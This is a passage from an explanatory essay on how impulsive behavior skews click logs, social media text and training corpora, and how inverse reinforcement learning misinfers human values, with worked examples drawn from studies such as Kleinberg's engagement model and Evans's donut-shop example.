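In *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) argue that the norms people see on social media are often more extreme than offline norms, which gives a false impression of what others think. A corpus of social media posts would presumably contain the same distortion. On Reddit, though, the most persistent offenders account for little of the toxicity. When Kumar and colleagues grouped abusive accounts by behavior, occasional offenders, typically toxic in about 2 percent of their comments, wrote around 70 percent of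 the toxic comments, while the worst 4 percent of abusive accounts wrote only 3 percent.

The occasional offenders are better evidence of impulse than the persistent ones, because their toxic comments differ from how they usually write. They mostly attacked strangers, which also suggests that they hadn't planned it. But people don't necessarily regret comments that are out of character. Toxic comments rose by 30 percent at the peak of the reaction to the murder of George Floyd in 2020, and many people who swore at strangers that week probably still think they were right to be angry.

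### Turning down the heaviest posters

If a few extreme users distort online text, giving them less weight should make it calmer. William Brady and colleagues tested this on social media feeds in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2026. They recruited 2,000 Americans who used Bluesky, a service similar to Twitter, and randomly assigned each person one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest posts first, and the third moved the most prolific posters down to reduce the influence of extreme users.

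According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed contained roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. The redesigned feed contained less outrage and less toxic content than the engagement feed. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

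It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from reducing the influence of prolific users. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, reports that the redesigned feed gave less weight to certain accounts without evaluating what they posted. But the university's announcement describes the design as also "lowering the probability of toxic posts". If the ranking penalized toxicity itself, the fall in toxic posts is weak evidence that the prolific users were responsible for them.

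The comparison was also with a feed that had amplified toxic posts. A program that copies every public post would collect something closer to Bluesky's unranked conversation, in which 6 percent of posts were toxic. Reweighting the authors in a corpus would have to lower that 6 percent.

The experiment also tested whether ranking changes what people write. Participants with the engagement feed didn't post, like or share differently from the others during the eight weeks. But in the earlier browser-extension experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people whose feeds hid toxic posts wrote less toxic posts themselves. So ranking may affect the text that a model later learns from, but the evidence is mixed.

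### Bad moods and late nights

The same person may write thoughtfully in the morning and lash out after a bad day. *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) tested how mood affects trolling among 667 people recruited online. Participants took a five-minute quiz, which was either easy or so hard that people averaged two correct answers out of 15. They then joined a discussion of an article in favor of voting for Hillary Clinton, where the first three comments were either civil or offensive. Two experts, who didn't know which version a participant had seen, labeled a post as trolling if it was offensive, irrelevant or designed to provoke.

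After an easy quiz and civil comments, 35 percent of posts were trolling. The hard quiz alone raised this to 49 percent, offensive comments alone to 47 percent, and both together to 68 percent. Few people would say on reflection that failing to unscramble a word is a good reason to insult a stranger, so this is good evidence that a passing mood can affect what people write. But the researchers required everyone to post at least once. Outside an experiment, many people in a bad mood presumably close the page without posting.

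Cheng and colleagues also analyzed 16.5 million posts from CNN.com, where readers had flagged 3.5 percent of posts, typically as abusive. About a quarter of the flagged posts came from people with no flagged posts in earlier discussions. When someone with no earlier flagged posts wrote one that readers flagged, readers also flagged that person's next post in a different discussion 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.1 percent for similar users without a flagged post.

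The risk of a second flagged post was highest when people posted again within five minutes, and fell as more time passed. This is consistent with tempers cooling, though Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that people with better impulse control may simply wait longer before posting.

The time of day made very little difference. Among posts by the same users, readers flagged 4.3 percent of those written between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. and 4.1 percent of those written in the morning. Even if people are much more impulsive late at night, that barely affects how often they write something abusive, so a corpus of only late-night comments would be almost as civil as one of only morning comments.

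### Posts that people take back

Here, a post is impulsive only if its author would disown it after reflection, so regret is the most relevant evidence. There is no reliable figure for the share of posts that people regret, but deletions are easier to count. Gummadi and Kate found that more than 28 percent of six-year-old public tweets were no longer accessible. But that figure includes tweets by people who had closed their accounts or made them private, and people also delete tweets for trivial reasons such as typos.

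*Analyzing Regrettable Communications on Twitter* (2022) cites earlier research in which outside readers could identify only 18 percent of deleted tweets as regrettable. Multiplying this by the share of inaccessible tweets suggests that about 5 percent of tweets are recognizably regrettable and later withdrawn. This is little more than a guess, because the two figures come from different samples and not every inaccessible tweet was individually deleted. It also omits regret that outsiders can't recognize from the text or that doesn't lead the author to delete the tweet.

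Not all deleted tweets look impulsive either. Bhattacharya and Ganguly, in *Characterizing Deleted Tweets and Their Authors*, found that deleted tweets contain more swearing and negative sentiment than other tweets, and that people who delete tweets tend to be less conscientious. But the deleted tweets also showed signs of thoughtful construction, so people may have written some of them carefully and regretted them later.

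Deletion makes web text less impulsive than a click log in one respect. If an author removes a post before anyone copies the page into a corpus, no model learns from it, whereas a regretted click normally stays in the log. Moderators also deleted more than one in five comments on CNN.com, though some of those were harmless comments in discussions they removed entirely.

A Twitter experiment came closer to observing reflection itself. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, studied 219,052 people who wrote an offensive reply in English during six weeks in early 2021. For half of them, Twitter held back the reply and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could send it as it was, edit it or delete it. Twitter prompted each person at most twice a day.

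People sent 69 percent of these replies unchanged, canceled 9 percent and revised 22 percent. In a sample of the revised replies, only 37 percent had become less offensive. Some people had only replaced a few letters of a swear word with asterisks, and 3 percent of the revisions made the reply more offensive. People therefore withdrew or softened about one offensive reply in six. Over the six weeks, users in the group that received the prompts sent 6.4 percent fewer offensive replies than the rest.

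Katsaros and colleagues had also expected people in the prompted group to delete fewer tweets afterwards, because the prompt would lead them to reconsider hasty ones before posting. Deletions didn't change, so either the prompt prevented little regret or most deletions have other causes.

Offensive replies were also a small part of what these people wrote. Users in the group without prompts sent an average of 199 replies, about six of them offensive. If people would withdraw or soften a sixth of those after a moment's thought, that is roughly one reply in 200. The true share of regrettable replies could be larger, since a few seconds isn't long to calm down and the experiment didn't cover inoffensive replies. It could also be smaller, because some people may have backed down only because they feared Twitter would punish them. But people stood by most of their offensive replies when asked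 to reconsider, which is a problem for measuring impulse by counting insults.

### What ends up in a training corpus

How much commenters' behavior affects a language model depends on how many comments are in its training data, which is often hard to find out. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) points out that text collected from the web isn't sorted into categories, and that it isn't clear how the choice of web corpus affects a model. Early language models also differed in their training data. Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books, while OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of web pages.

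OpenAI built WebText from pages whose links on Reddit had earned at least three upvotes. Reddit users' tastes therefore helped determine which pages got in, but the text came mainly from the linked pages, including many news articles.

Leading AI companies now publish little about their training text, so the best-documented corpora are open ones. Most draw on Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of billions of web pages. Dolma, a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, contains about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of its text comes from Common Crawl, and the rest includes code, scientific papers, books, Wikipedia and Reddit. Reddit posts and comments supply about 3 percent of the tokens, but the total share of conversation is higher because the Common Crawl pages include other forums and comment sections.

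Dolma also excludes Reddit comments that were shorter than 500 characters or had fewer than three votes. Kumar and colleagues studied only comments of up to 300 characters, because toxicity classifiers work poorly on very long text. So none of the toxic comments in their study would have been long enough for Dolma. Even if the evidence that short comments are hostile is sound, it may have little bearing on a corpus that excludes them.

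Other filters favor text that looks edited. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognize web pages that resembled WebText, Wikipedia and books, and used it to decide which Common Crawl pages to keep. Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of text to 570 gigabytes. Google's C4 corpus, also made from Common Crawl, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, which many hasty comments lack. It also excluded every page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms.

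A word list is a crude way to remove angry writing. It excludes calm pages about sex and pages where one commenter swore, but it misses hostility in polite language. It would also have missed some of the Twitter users who put asterisks in their swear words. Toxicity classifiers can catch more of this, but they detect offensiveness, and the Twitter experiment suggests that people are usually willing to stand by their offensive posts. A filter could remove nearly all insults from a corpus without much affecting boasts, rumors or reckless financial advice.

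Some developers want comments in their training data, though. Kim and Noh classified the Naver comments with KC-Electra, a Korean model trained on a lot of informal writing, such as online comments. It did slightly better at the task than models trained on more general Korean text. Who wrote the comments, and in what mood, matters a great deal for a model of this kind.

### The weight of careful writing

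Books, encyclopedias, laws and edited journalism are mostly the product of deliberation, since authors revise them and often editors or committees do too. Their length also gives them more influence on a language model. Quick actions can far outnumber slow ones in a click log, but a language model is trained on every word, and people who take their time usually write more words. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had taken an easy quiz and seen civil comments wrote posts averaging 44 words, compared with 29 words for people who had taken a hard quiz and seen offensive comments, though this difference could be due to chance. A 90,000-word novel contains as many words as about 3,100 comments of 29 words.

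Text can also describe an impulse and the writer's regret about it. A purchase log would record only the cigarettes bought by the reluctant smoker in Evans and colleagues' example, but the same person might write a long forum post about wanting to stop, or a letter to an advice column. Web text contains many such posts, as well as novels about ruinous affairs and memoirs of addiction. These texts contain evidence of a reflective preference that would be missing from a record of the person's behavior.

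There is a reasonably good case that unfiltered comment sections overrepresent impulsive behavior, but the case is weak for web text as a whole. Filtered corpora may well underrepresent it, since most everyday impulses, such as eating another handful of chips, never lead anyone to write anything.

A corpus of careful writing is also biased, because people who choose their words carefully also think about how they will appear. Someone writing a dating profile is more likely to mention hiking than watching television, and someone may revise a wedding speech for a week to sound generous. Such deliberate writing can still be a poor guide to what the author would want after calm reflection, and it may be less candid than an angry reply.

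Careful writing also comes from a narrow group. Few people write books, laws or newspaper articles, and those who do are probably more educated than average and more practiced at defending their views in print. Giving published writing more weight would reduce the influence of people who comment in anger, but also of people whose only public writing is an occasional online post.

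## What goes wrong when impulsive choices are read as rational ones?

Suppose a person opens an app and can either watch a short video or read an article. They pick the video 80 percent of the time when they choose fast and 10 percent of the time when they choose slowly. The next day, they stand by their slow choices and wish they had made their fast ones the same way. If 90 of every 100 recorded choices are fast, those 100 include 72 videos chosen fast and one chosen slowly, so 73 percent of the recorded choices are videos.

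A program that uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 infers that a video is worth 0.99 units more than an article. From the slow choices alone, it would infer that a video is worth 2.20 units less.

The program starts ranking videos above articles when more than about 57 percent of the records come from fast moments, which is a fairly ordinary mix. If f is the share of records from fast moments, people choose videos in 0.8f + 0.1(1 − f) of all records, which passes one half at f = 4/7. Below that share, the program ranks articles first but still underrates them. For example, when half of the records come from fast moments, it puts articles ahead by only 0.20.

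Reweighting the log would correct only part of this error. Suppose half of this person's real choices are fast, and the app records too many of them. Reweighting the log to match real life would correct the sample and put articles ahead by 0.20. The other 2 units of error would remain, because the program would still treat fast and slow choices as equally informative. To get to 2.20, it would have to exclude the fast choices completely, which would require a way to identify them.

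The totals don't contain that information. Someone who picks videos 73 percent of the time at any speed, and is happy to, would produce the same 73 videos and 27 articles. If the app also records how long each choice took, the program can estimate which moments were slow. Its labels must be very accurate, though, because slow moments are so rare in this log that mislabeled fast ones can easily outnumber them. Suppose it labels 80 percent of moments correctly. It then labels 26 of the 100 records as slow, but 18 of those are really fast. Videos make up 58 percent of the 26, so the program still ranks them first. Articles come out ahead only if more than about 87 percent of the labels are right. Even at 95 percent, the program puts articles ahead by just 0.73, a third of the true figure.

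### Worse than a blank slate

A program that had never seen the log would have no estimate of whether the person values videos or articles more, which is better than a confident wrong estimate. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that in more complicated settings, too, learning from choices wrongly assumed to be rational can be worse than learning nothing. The study used simulated people because nobody can check a program's conclusions against a real person's reward function.

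The simplest artificial world had ten situations, two possible actions in each, and 64 candidate reward functions. The simulated people had biases such as caring only about the near future or overestimating their control over events. A program observed each person's actions and updated the probability it assigned to each candidate being the true reward function. When it treated a systematically biased person as rational apart from random noise, its estimates could end up less accurate than the ones it started with. For example, a program that starts by treating all 64 candidates as equally likely gives the true one a 1.6 percent chance. Misleading behavior can lead it to assign nearly all the probability to a different candidate and almost none to the true one.

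The program did better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength of the bias wrong. When the bias was modeled correctly, biased people's preferences could even be easier to infer than those of perfectly rational people. In a driving simulation, rational drivers merged and stayed in their lane whether or not they liked speed, so their driving didn't reveal their preference. Short-sighted drivers started to pass on the right if they liked speed and stayed in their lane if they didn't. But real people are harder to model, because they have several biases at once and psychologists probably haven't identified all of them.

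### How wrong can a nearly right model be?

No behavioral model will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right one leads to nearly the right values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied this mathematically. Suppose a person's behavior follows one rule, g, while the program assumes another, f. The program looks for a reward function that would produce the observed behavior if f were true. Skalse and Abate call f "ε-robust" to g if every reward function the program could arrive at in this way is within a distance ε of the true one. (They add some technical conditions, such as that the program never sees behavior that f rules out.)

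Their distance between two reward functions runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if the rankings are more or less unrelated. The example has only two options, a video and an article, so the wrong order is the opposite order and the program's error is 1.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that a program using the Boltzmann rule still gets the order of policies right if it assumes the wrong β, since this only stretches or shrinks the rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this is the only mistake the program can make about the rule and still get the order exactly right. Reading impulses as rational choices is a different kind of mistake, because someone who prefers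 articles and chooses by the Boltzmann rule picks videos at most half of the time, however low β is. No value of β can explain picking them 73 percent of the time.

Errors in the discount rate matter much more. The discount rate, γ, is the number by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate prove that if a program assumes even a slightly wrong γ, its error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. They illustrate why with a person who can reach a destination directly or by a detour, but the same problem can arise during an evening at home. Suppose a person can go straight to bed, which is worth 0, or clean the kitchen first. They go straight to bed 73 percent of the time, so cleaning must be worth about 1 unit less to them, counting the effort tonight and the pleasure of a clean kitchen tomorrow. They value tomorrow's pleasure at 0.90 of its full worth, but the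 program assumes 0.88.

Many combinations of effort and pleasure fit this behavior. For example, cleaning might take 89 units of effort tonight and bring 100 units of pleasure tomorrow. At the program's assumed discount rate of 0.88, cleaning is then worth −89 + 0.88 × 100 = −1. But at the person's real rate of 0.90, it is worth −89 + 0.90 × 100 = +1. A household robot that planned with these rewards and the correct rate would calculate that the person should clean the kitchen, which they usually prefer not to do. When the effort and pleasure are larger, a smaller error in the rate can have the same effect. If the program assumes 0.898, this happens with 899 units of effort and 1,000 units of pleasure.

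Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this is a worst case. Their definition counts a model as failing if a single bad reward function fits the behavior, even if the program would probably have chosen a more sensible one, such as one in which cleaning loses 1 unit of reward and gains nothing. A designer can also rule out extreme rewards in advance. If nothing in the example can be worth more than 10 units, a discount rate that is off by 0.02 changes the value of cleaning by at most 0.2, and the program ranks the options correctly. Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions, but warn that they help only if the designer's allowed rewards include the person's true ones.

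For impulsive people, the error in the discount rate is probably larger than 0.02. In the hyperbolic example with k = 0.2, a one-day wait starting today cuts a reward to 0.83 of its value, while the same wait starting on day 30 cuts it only to 0.97. A program that assumes a constant rate must be off by at least 0.07 for one of these waits. An error of that size can cancel out a preference of 1 unit when the stakes are about 14, which isn't extreme. The theorems only compare constant rates with each other, and Skalse and Abate leave hyperbolic discounting to future work.

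They also prove a more general result about any behavioral model in which small changes in reward produce small changes in behavior. For example, someone who values videos 0.02 units more than articles picks them 50.5 percent of the time, and someone who values them 0.02 units less picks them 49.5 percent of the time. If the model's predictions are off by one percentage point, the program can confuse these two people, who have opposite preferences. Requiring rewards to be reasonably large doesn't remove the problem, because large rewards can nearly cancel out, as the drawbacks and benefits of cleaning do.

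This result is less serious than it sounds because the distance doesn't account for the strength of preferences. A person who barely prefers articles loses very little by seeing videos instead, but the distance gives this mistake the same weight as getting a strong preference backward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct a worst case, in which a tiny bias at exactly the actions the program observes produces a huge error in the inferred rewards. But they prove that, under a certain condition, the average error in the rewards is at most 2/c times the error in the behavioral model, where c is larger when behavior depends more sharply on rewards. The condition is roughly that making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. In tests on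 simple grid worlds and a spacecraft landing game, partly with data from real players, they found that small errors in the model led to small errors in the rewards.

Skalse and Abate object that this condition is hard to interpret, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether it normally holds. They also object to measuring error by the numerical difference between rewards, since two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank everything in opposite orders. This second objection is fair when the rewards for different outcomes are nearly equal, but Hong and colleagues' result still gives developers a reason to improve their behavioral models a little at a time.

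It is less reassuring about impulses, because the model's error there isn't small. Even if the program in the video example were given the correct values, with articles worth 2.20 units more than videos, the Boltzmann rule would predict videos in 10 percent of choices, while the log would show them in 73 percent. That gap is enough to explain why the program goes wrong, without either worst-case theorem.

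### Ten items, and nothing to show for them

Many services learn from how long people stay as well as from what they pick. Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform whose operators want users to be happy but can observe only the length of their sessions. Assuming good intentions rules out greed as the explanation if the platform still serves its users badly.

In this model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time. System 2, the considered self, gets an average value of v from each item while it is interested. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, later items are worth nothing to it. W is what the user could have gained by doing something else in the time one item takes. System 1, the impulsive self, reacts faster. With probability p, an item hooks system 1, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise,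 system 2 decides whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

While system 2 is interested, the user sees one item for certain, another with probability q, another with probability q², and so on. On average, this comes to 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) items, each with a net value of v − W. Once system 2 is done, system 1 may still keep the user there for another item with probability p, one more with probability p², and so on, which comes to p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs the user W. Adding the two stretches together gives

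expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8. If nothing hooks the user, a session lasts five items and is worth 5. As the content becomes more moreish, the session gets longer and the user gets less out of it:

| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Average items per session | Average utility per session |
|---|---|---|
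| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 6/7 | 0 | 0 |

The platform could also have reached ten items by showing content that stays interesting for longer. If q rises to 0.9 and p stays at 0, a session again lasts ten items on average, but it is worth 10 to the user. A platform that measures only average session length would see the same improvement in both cases, from five items to ten.

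In the last row of the table, a visit would leave the user 1 unit worse off on average, so System 2 chooses not to visit, and the average session drops from ten items to none. The platform's numbers improve with every change until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the content with the longest sessions is always worth exactly nothing to the user. This would explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

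The abrupt exit depends on users correctly predicting what a visit will be like. Someone who underestimates how easily the feed hooks them would keep coming back even when p is 6/7, and would be worse off after each visit. The platform would then get no warning.

Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since the qualities that hook system 1 may also appeal to system 2. Kleinberg and colleagues consider content whose value rises with its moreishness. If v is 2 + p, with the same W and q as before, the user does best when p is about 0.55. A session then lasts about six items and is worth 6.5 to the user, compared with 5 for content with no pull. But a platform that maximizes session length will raise p to about 0.90, where a session lasts between 14 and 15 items and is worth nothing. Longer sessions are better for the user until p reaches about 0.55 and worse after that, and the session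 lengths don't show where the change happens.

Long sessions can mislead a platform even if nobody acts on impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap may need to watch many mediocre videos when one good video would have been enough. If p = 0 and W = 1, content with v = 3 and q = 0.8 holds people for five items and is worth 10, while content with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9 holds them for ten items and is worth 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or keeps people interested for longer while giving them less value per item.

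When neither applies, maximizing engagement works well for users. Suppose no content hooks people more than 5 percent of the time, every item's average value is within 0.05 of 2, and the best content holds people for ten items. By Kleinberg and colleagues' formula, users of a platform that maximizes session length then lose at most 1.1 of about 10 units of value.

A platform can't tell from session length alone which kind of feed it has. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably getting more moreish. The platform can also suggest a break, which gives system 2 a chance to take over. People who are still interested will carry on, while those who were merely hooked will tend to leave. Or it can turn on autoplay. If viewing of celebrity gossip then rises much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

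These tests work only if the designer has a good idea of how breaks and autoplay affect people. The design of a page can also make impulses more likely. If each thumbnail independently has a 10 percent chance of triggering system 1, a page with ten thumbnails has about a 65 percent chance of doing so. Offering more choices can therefore lengthen sessions by triggering impulses as well as by helping users find what they value.

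The model is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues don't estimate p or q for any real service. For a rough sense of scale, suppose system 2 didn't want 31 percent of the items in a session, matching Allcott and colleagues' estimate of the share of social media use that comes from self-control problems. With W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, p would then be about 0.69. The user would get 2.75 from a session, compared with 5 from content that never hooked them, but would still be better off than if they had stayed away.

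The model is probably too pessimistic in assuming that items have no value once system 2 is done, since people often partly enjoy the videos they regret. It also leaves out habit, so a user's weakness for the feed never grows with use, which probably makes the model too optimistic in other places.

### Teaching the algorithm by refusing

Some users skip things they would enjoy because they don't want to be shown more of them. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how farsighted users must be for this to work. In Shirali's model, system 2 decides whether to accept a recommendation, and system 1 decides how long the user stays. The algorithm is designed to keep users engaged for as long as possible, and it learns what kind of user each person is from what they accept and refuse.

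One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a certain singer. The singer's songs are distracting, but once they start, the person lets them play for a long time. Other users do want to hear the singer. If this person accepts the singer's songs too, the algorithm has no reason to recommend anything else. If they refuse, they get no music for the moment, but since the singer's committed listeners never refuse, the algorithm learns that this person isn't one of them.

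Suppose each stretch of calm music is worth 10 to this person and each stretch of the singer is worth 9. Accepting every time brings 9 now and 9 on every later occasion. Refusing once brings nothing now and 10 on every later occasion. If the person discounts each later occasion by a factor γ, refusing is worthwhile when γ × 10 is greater than 9. In general, with r(b) for the better option and r(a) for the tempting one, γ must be greater than r(a)/r(b). Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many occasions ahead the person takes into account. Refusing pays only if

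1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)).

In the example, the horizon has to be longer than ten occasions. It would have to be longer than two if the singer were worth only 5, and longer than 100 if the singer were worth 9.9. So the less people gain each time, the more foresight they need. Even small losses add up, because someone with too short a horizon accepts the singer every time and loses 1 unit on each occasion for as long as they use the service. A more farsighted person takes a fixed loss at the start and then hears calm music.

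This threshold applies when so many other users want the singer that the algorithm recommends the singer by default. If a large enough share of users want calm music and refuse the singer often enough, the algorithm will recommend calm music from the start, so how well one person's refusals work depends partly on other users.

The more tempting a recommendation is, the more consistently people have to turn it down before the algorithm does better with something else. If the singer keeps people listening for 20 songs and calm music keeps them for five, the algorithm does better with the singer unless people refuse more than three-quarters of the time, because accepting a quarter of the time still averages five songs.

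Shirali then adds a button that users can click to show that they aren't interested. Clicking is informative because it is a small nuisance with no benefit of its own. A person can click and still listen to the singer some of the time, so they give up less to make their preference known. If the nuisance of a click is 0.25 units, the horizon needed in the example falls from ten occasions to eight. If the singer kept people for only ten songs instead of 20, the horizon would fall to just under six.

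Shirali describes the reduction as significant, but the formula limits it. The button can shorten the horizon by at most the shorter listening time divided by the longer one. If the singer keeps people for 20 songs and calm music keeps them for five, that is a quarter. The button therefore helps least with the most tempting content. A platform that makes more money when people listen longer also has little reason to provide it.

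The model probably understates the burden on real users. It assumes that people know exactly what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm fully accounts for how they use refusals. It also assumes that system 2 makes every decision to start, although many people open an app without thinking. What a person wants can also change within a day. The same fan may spend the afternoon training the algorithm not to play the singer's songs, then want to hear them all evening.

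If the person gives up and accepts whatever comes, their record is useless for finding out what they wanted. The committed fan accepts the singer every time, and so does the worker who would have preferred calm music but didn't look far enough ahead to hold out for it. The algorithm in Shirali's model learns only from what people accept and refuse, so it can't distinguish the two.

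## Can an algorithm model the impulse and recover the value behind it?

People who want the same things can leave very different records, depending on how they deal with temptation. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a gym. Joining has a value of −1, the effort of a workout has a value of −16, and the benefits, which come later still, have a value of 30. When deciding whether to join, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 divides the value of the effort by 2 and that of the benefits by 3. The plan is then worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so joining makes sense. Once at the gym, the person no longer discounts the effort, and the benefits now seem worth only 15, so the person would rather go home.

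A naive person doesn't expect this change of mind, so they join the gym and then go home without exercising. A sophisticated person expects it and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate also describe a resolute person, who joins and sticks to the plan. All three place the same value on fitness and have the same dislike of effort. But a program that assumed rational choice might conclude that the naive person likes paying for memberships and that the sophisticated person doesn't care about fitness.

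Several researchers have tried to avoid such mistakes by writing programs that model temptation as well as values. The programs differ in how many assumptions about psychology the programmer builds in.

### Lunch past the donut shop

Evans and colleagues supply a lot. Their program assumes that temptation takes the form of hyperbolic discounting, and that a person is naive, sophisticated or free of temptation altogether. A person in situation s who considers taking action a after a delay of d steps values it at

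EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1).

U(s, a) is the action's immediate utility, s′ is the situation it leads to, and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. People choose by the Boltzmann rule, with EU in place of R. They use d = 0 because they are acting now. The naive and sophisticated types differ only in how they predict a′. Naive people assume they will weigh their next choice as they do now, with a delay of d + 1. Sophisticated people reset the delay to 0, because the choice will be immediate when they reach it.

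In Evans and colleagues' example, someone walks to lunch through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut store. One branch is two steps from the start. The other is three steps from the start, beside the shortest route to the cafe, and the cafe is two steps past the second branch. A detour to the cafe that avoids the donuts takes seven steps. Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −9 one step later, while the cafe is worth nothing on arrival and 12 one step later.

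From the starting point, with k = 1, the nearer donut store is worth 10/3 − 9/4 ≈ 1.1 and the cafe is worth 12/7 ≈ 1.7. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the cafe by the shortest route. When she reaches the second donut store, a donut is worth 10 − 9/2 = 5.5 and the cafe only 12/4 = 3, so she goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, realizes that the short route would end in a donut, which is worth only 0.7 from the start. The detour to the cafe is worth 12/9 ≈ 1.3, so she takes it.

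A rational person would have gone to the closer store for a donut or kept walking to the cafe, and Alice did neither. The program can explain her behavior either as a lot of random error or as naive planning. If she is naive, her route also puts bounds on how much she values the cafe. With the figures above, if the cafe were worth less than about 7.6 to her, she would have gone straight to the nearer donut store, and if it were worth more than 22, she would have walked past the second one.

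The person's values, type, discounting, error rate and beliefs are all unknown, so the program tries many combinations and gives more weight to those that make the observed walks more likely. In the main example, the same person makes three trips, going to a donut store twice and to the cafe once, by the long detour. Based on destinations alone, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 would put the value of donuts 0.69 above that of the cafe. Evans and colleagues' program instead gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe.

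It reaches this answer because of the detour. Someone who prefers donuts, or who prefers the cafe and isn't tempted, has no reason to take the long way to the cafe. A sophisticated person who prefers the cafe does have a reason, and may still end up with donuts on days when every route to the cafe passes them. A program that leaves out temptation infers that the person prefers donuts and must treat the detour as a random mistake. The probability of 0.59 therefore depends on the error rate the program assumes, and it rose when Evans and colleagues made a high error rate less likely from the start. A probability of 0.59 means odds of only about 1.4 to 1, which is reasonable after three lunches but far from conclusive.

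To check whether these inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues asked people to make them too. In one experiment, 120 people first saw evidence from two earlier trips that the walker preferred the cafe. They then rated explanations for Alice's or Beth's route, and the highest-rated were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. Another 71 people saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. Temptation was less popular with this group, who more often suggested that Alice didn't know about the closer store or liked the other one better, or that Beth was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. The program also rated mistaken beliefs and simple preferences above temptation.

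In the last experiment, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54 percent of their judgments favored the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so they may have been evenly split. Agreement with human judges is also a limited test, since people often misjudge what others want, and here there was no real walker to ask.

Researchers are still developing this approach. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences together with discounting, occasional lapses, and a tendency to repeat earlier choices. However, it analyzes the decisions of language models, not people.

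### A donut today, kale tomorrow

Temptation can also be modeled as a conflict between two sets of values. In Alexander Peysakhovich's *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018), a dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1 values the donut at 1 and the kale at 0, while system 2 values the donut at −1 and the kale at 1. System 2 makes the choice, but it has to pay for overruling system 1:

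V(a) = r₂(a) − ψ(r₁(a*) − r₁(a))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' rewards, a* is the option system 1 likes best, and ψ is the cost of self-control. Eating the donut takes no self-control and is worth −1. The kale is worth 1 − ψ, so the dieter chooses it only if ψ is at most 2.

Now suppose the dieter is choosing a snack for tomorrow. Both systems discount tomorrow's rewards: system 2 multiplies them by γ₂, and system 1 by a smaller number, γ₁. The donut is worth −γ₂ and the kale γ₂ − ψγ₁, so the dieter chooses kale if ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁. With the values Peysakhovich uses in a simulation, 0.99 and 0.6, this limit is 3.3. A person whose ψ is between 2 and 3.3 will eat a donut today but commit to kale for tomorrow. The commitment has to be binding, because if they only paid to have kale available tomorrow, they would still eat the donut.

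Peysakhovich tested what a program would learn from such a person in a small grid containing one donut and one kale smoothie. With ψ set to 5, simulated dieters who started far enough from the donut walked around it to the kale, while those who started close to it ate it. Ordinary IRL could explain the second group only by giving the donut a positive reward. It made this mistake even when given 50 walks from every starting square and the correct discount rates. An assistant that relied on IRL's estimate would offer the dieter a donut when the alternative was nothing, leaving them worse off by system 2's standard.

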